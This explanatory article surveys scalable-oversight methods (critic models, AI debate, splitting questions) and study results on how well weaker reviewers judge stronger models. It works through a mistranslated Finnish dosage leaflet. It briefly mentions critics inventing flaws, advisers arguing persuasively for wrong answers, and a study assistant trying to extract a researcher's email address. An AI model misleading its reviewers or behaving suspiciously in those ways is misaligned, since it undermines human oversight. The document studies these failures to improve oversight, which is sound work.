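Suppose an English clinic asks a model to translate a leaflet into Finnish. The leaflet tells patients to take one tablet a week, but the translation has *kerran päivässä* ("once a day"). Nobody at the clinic reads Finnish, so the reviewer can't write their own translation first or think of a better one, and every Finnish sentence looks equally plausible to them.

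They don't have to learn Finnish to catch this error, though. If someone points to *päivässä*, they can check in a dictionary that *päivä* means "day" and that the word for "week" is *viikko*. Judging one specific objection can be much easier than judging a whole answer, and research on scalable oversight often relies on this difference.

Researchers have tried three main ways to give the reviewer an easier question:

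- A second model looks for faults, and the reviewer checks the faults it reports.
- Two models argue for different answers, and the reviewer decides which has the better case.
- A model splits the question into smaller ones that the reviewer may be able to answer.

### Asking another model what is wrong

For the leaflet, a critique could work like this:

1. The reviewer starts a new conversation and gives a second model the English text and the translation.
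2. They ask it to quote any words that are wrong and explain what those words mean.
3. They look up the quoted words and act only on the objections that hold up.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Saunders and others in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they were shown a model's critiques. OpenAI's CriticGPT applied the idea to code in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that such critiques helped people find flaws in model-written code, but that the critics sometimes invented problems.

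Invented problems matter less if the reviewer can check them. Suppose the clinic has 100 translated leaflets, 10 of them with a serious error. A critic finds the error in 8 of the 10 and reports a nonexistent error in 30 of the other 90. A reviewer who believes every objection will reject 38 leaflets, of which only 21% are faulty. If the reviewer instead looks up each objection and judges 90% correctly, they will reject about seven faulty leaflets and three sound ones. Looking up the objections raises the likelihood ratio of a rejection from 2.4 to about 22.

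Critics can raise far more false alarms than this, as the AI review in the earlier test on scientific code did.

A reviewer can also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues point out that most experiments count whether judges reject a flawed answer, not whether they find the flaw. The clinic might send the leaflet back over a grammar mistake that isn't there and receive a new version that still wrongly says "once a day".

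Elasky and colleagues tested how much a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. The stronger model solved programming or logic problems and argued for its solutions, and the weaker model judged whether they were right. In another version, the stronger model also acted as a critic, stating whether it agreed with each solution and why.

The critic raised the judge's score in three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that weights right and wrong solutions equally. The judges in those pairs accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic made no clear difference in the other two pairs.

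In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than only summarising them. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16% to 31% with one. The critique seems to have replaced the judge's checking instead of guiding it. With only five pairs, this explanation is a hypothesis, and people may behave differently.

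One critique gave most of the benefit. In the successful pairs, letting the two sides reply to each other changed at most 6% of verdicts.

The critic in this experiment was free to agree with the solution, and it mostly erred by failing to object rather than by inventing objections. "What is wrong with this?" implies that something is wrong, so a reviewer could instead ask, "Is this translation correct? If not, which words are wrong?" Elasky and colleagues didn't compare the two wordings, but the second makes it easier for the model to report that it found no errors.

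### Asking which argument survives

Geoffrey Irving and others proposed debate as a way to oversee AI in 2018. It usually works as follows:

1. Two copies of a model each receive a different answer to defend.
2. Each writes an opening argument.
3. Over a few rounds, they reply to each other and point out flaws.
4. The reviewer, whom researchers call the judge, decides which answer is right.

If one copy of the model has to argue that the Finnish leaflet says "once a week", the other can quote the word *päivässä* ("per day") and cite its dictionary entry. Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

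*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human debaters, most of them from a university debating team. Judges answered two-option questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters had read the stories and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser who was randomly assigned one of the two answers to argue for. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the researchers found no difference between the two methods.

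In 46% of the judges' mistakes in these debates, the debater with the right answer missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody could challenge their final reasoning.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). On similar questions, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser, and 60% with no help.

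They also varied how persuasive the models were, using another model as the judge. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. With a single adviser, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate, since there was no opponent to expose a convincing argument for the wrong answer.

In both experiments, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Elasky and colleagues note that debate has less of an advantage when the judge can read the text too. So some of the benefit may come from debaters finding the relevant passages, and a reviewer could also get those passages from a model that simply quotes its sources.

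More recent experiments use topics on which people may already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had people judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and the adviser.

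| Experiment | Subject | Right with no arguments | Right after a debate | Right after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Unseen stories (human debaters) | – | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Unseen stories | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | COVID-19 | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | 41% | 58% | 49% |

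For the last two experiments, the third column shows what the debate groups believed beforehand. The groups with a single adviser started at 61% and 51%, so the adviser made people slightly less accurate both times.

The debates corrected some false beliefs, and the improvement from 41% to 58% is statistically significant, but 58% is not clearly better than guessing between two options. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, which puts the 95% confidence interval for the 58% at roughly 47% to 68%. The gap between 58% after a debate and 49% after a single adviser could also be due to chance.

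Combining several people's verdicts may help. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and gave more weight to the confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debates to 65% afterwards. Discussing a debate after judging it didn't improve people's answers. So a team that uses debates should probably collect each person's verdict separately and then count them.

Debate raised accuracy from 85% to 90% when GPT-5.2 was the judge, but lowered it from 72% to 48% when the judge was the small model Gemma-3-4B. A reviewer who has a small model judge a debate may therefore get a less accurate answer than if they had asked that model the original question.

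### What a debate has to beat

The single advisers in most of these experiments make debate look better than it might in practice. The researchers assigned each adviser an answer, which was wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this as a worst case, to represent a model that has learned to sound right whether or not it is.

Most reviewers check a model that gives the answer it would normally give. If the model is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time, which is better than any of the debate results in the table.

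Reviewers can still use debates to decide which answers to check. Suppose judges pick the right side 84% of the time, whether the model's answer is right or wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, then out of 100 answers, about 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 14 of the 90 right ones will lose their debates, so only about 37% of the losing answers are wrong. The likelihood ratio is 84/16, or about 5.3, which is better than for many of the questions in earlier sections.

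Judges may also do worse than 84% on the answers that the model gets wrong. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue better for the side they would have chosen. If a model wrongly believes that *päivässä* means "a week", the copy defending the right answer will be arguing against that belief, so the copy defending the mistake could be more persuasive. The experiments with stories don't test this well, because the debaters could look up the right evidence.

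A fairer comparison uses an adviser that argues for its own answer. Elasky and colleagues used this kind of adviser, and a critic still improved the verdicts in three of their five pairs. That is stronger evidence that an opposing view helps, but their judges were models. The experiments with human judges by Michael, Khan, Carro and their colleagues all used advisers with assigned answers, so they can't show how much debate would help someone reviewing an ordinary chatbot.

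### Splitting the question

A reviewer who can't judge the leaflet as a whole could answer a few smaller questions with a dictionary. Which Finnish word specifies how often to take the tablet? What does it mean? Does the English leaflet give the same frequency?

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with showing people the model's two most likely answers. The questions covered searchable facts, long stories and graduate-level science, and some asked whether an AI assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. The model was GPT-5-mini, and the participants were not experts in these subjects.

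The researchers focused on 122 questions for which the model had low confidence, because a team would be most likely to send these to a person. People working alone got 28.4% of them right. People who saw the model's top two answers, each with a short explanation, got 38.3% right, but the model alone got 37.7%, so adding a person made almost no difference.

Most of the improvement came from people accepting right answers. On questions the model got right, seeing its suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, but the difference was not significant.

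People took the model's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. If we count a refusal as a flag, people flagged 39% of wrong suggestions and 23% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.7. The model was wrong on 62% of all these questions, and on about 74% of those where people refused its suggestion.

People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Suggestions helped most when they were quick to check, such as when they told people what to look for in a long text. Explanations in the maze experiment also helped most when they were quick to check.

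To split the questions, Xu and colleagues used four steps:

1. The model broke each question into smaller ones, about nine on average.
2. It answered each smaller question and stated its confidence.
3. People answered those on which its confidence was below 80%, and could comment on the others.
4. The model combined everything into a final answer.

Overall, this produced the right answer 26.3% of the time, slightly less often than people working alone. But the results varied widely with the type of question.

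| Type of question | People alone | People shown the top two answers | Question split up | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable facts | 32% | 37% | 49% | 30% |
| Long stories | 35% | 54% | 54% | 63% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 20% | 27% | 23% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 36% | 44% | 17% | 33% |
| Very hard academic questions | 3% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Suspicious AI behaviour | 51% | 69% | 0% | 82% |

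Each row covers 11 to 46 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Splitting seems to suit questions that require several separate facts. For example, a person who doesn't know who won the presidential election in the year a politician was born can look up the birth year and then the election.

The score on suspicious behaviour was zero because the smaller questions didn't address it. When an AI assistant in one of the conversations was supposedly giving gardening advice, the model wrote smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. People could answer all of them correctly and still be no closer to answering the original question.

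Before starting on a list of smaller questions, a reviewer should therefore ask, "If I knew the answers to all of these, would I know whether the original answer was right?" For the leaflet, questions about spelling and layout would fail this test because they don't cover the dose.

It isn't clear whether splitting a question into smaller ones reduces overreliance. Xu and colleagues suggest that it might, because people answered the smaller questions without seeing the model's answers. But they also describe an interface that showed people those answers. In any case, when the model was wrong, people whose questions were split up got 20.5% right, about the same as people working alone.

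Deciding which questions to give to people was also difficult. In a larger set of 952 questions, the model was wrong while most people were right on only 8.9%. Giving people questions based on confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. For the questions about suspicious behaviour, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Choosing a reviewer

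The most knowledgeable reviewer isn't always the best one. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) describes two models that each got 803 of the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions right on their own. Both then reviewed the answers of a third model, which had got 786 right, and could keep or change each one.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right when answering alone | 803 | 803 |
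| Wrong answers corrected | 98 | 93 |
| Right answers spoiled | 122 | 66 |
| Right after review | 762 | 813 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected slightly more of the wrong answers than GPT-5.4 mini (46% against 43%), but it also spoiled more of the right ones (16% against 8%) and lowered accuracy overall. By the formula for challenging a model, Claude's reviews help only when fewer than about 75% of the original answers are right, while the limit for GPT-5.4 mini is about 84%. Here 78.6% of the original answers were right, so only GPT-5.4 mini's reviews could raise accuracy.

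These reviewers were models, but a team could test people the same way. The clinic could give two Finnish-speaking volunteers a set of translations that a professional has already checked, some right and some wrong, and count how many wrong translations each volunteer corrects and how many right ones they introduce errors into.

The team can choose between two reviewers by checking only the cases on which they disagree, because the cases on which they agree can't separate them. Bui and Mai illustrate this with 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. Two ways of producing the final figure gave different results in only five reports. Checking those five was enough to show that the two methods were equally accurate, but it took a check of all 48 to show that each was right in just eight. Comparing reviewers on their disagreements can therefore identify the better one without revealing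 that both are poor.

People may also be better at catching some kinds of error than others. In one set of conversations that Xu and colleagues studied, people noticed when an assistant was trying to get a researcher's email address from someone, while the model noticed suspicious links. The numbers were small, but the result suggests a team should match the reviewer to the kind of error it expects.

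### When the reviewer is wrong

When a model knows more than its reviewer and their answers differ, the reviewer may be wrong. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists wrote 50 unpublished research problems, each with a numerical answer that is hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could use a search engine and run programs, solved 49 of the 50.

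Its score was lower at first because the researchers marked several more of its answers wrong when they didn't match the experts' solutions. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own work. After they corrected these, all of the disputed answers turned out to be right.

As with any flag, a mismatch with the experts' solution is weaker evidence against a model that makes fewer errors. Suppose the experts' solutions are wrong for three of 50 problems. If a strong model solves those three correctly and gets only one other problem wrong, there will be four mismatches, and the experts will be wrong in three of them.

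In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found many more right answers that graders had rejected. They asked physicists to examine questions that models appeared to have answered wrongly on six well-known tests. On the three tests drawn from public sources, the model was at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. In the others, the question or official solution was faulty, or the grading program had rejected a right answer. For instance, one program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although it equals the official solution of √6P/18.

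For four of the six tests, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. This is a good way to find right answers that graders rejected, but it can't find wrong answers that they accepted. A faulty official solution can cause both mistakes, since a model that makes the same error will get full marks.

A reviewer whose answer differs from the model's should therefore check both. It may help to show both answers to another expert, without saying which is the model's, and ask for the first step where they differ. In the rope example, the expert would find that the answers don't differ.
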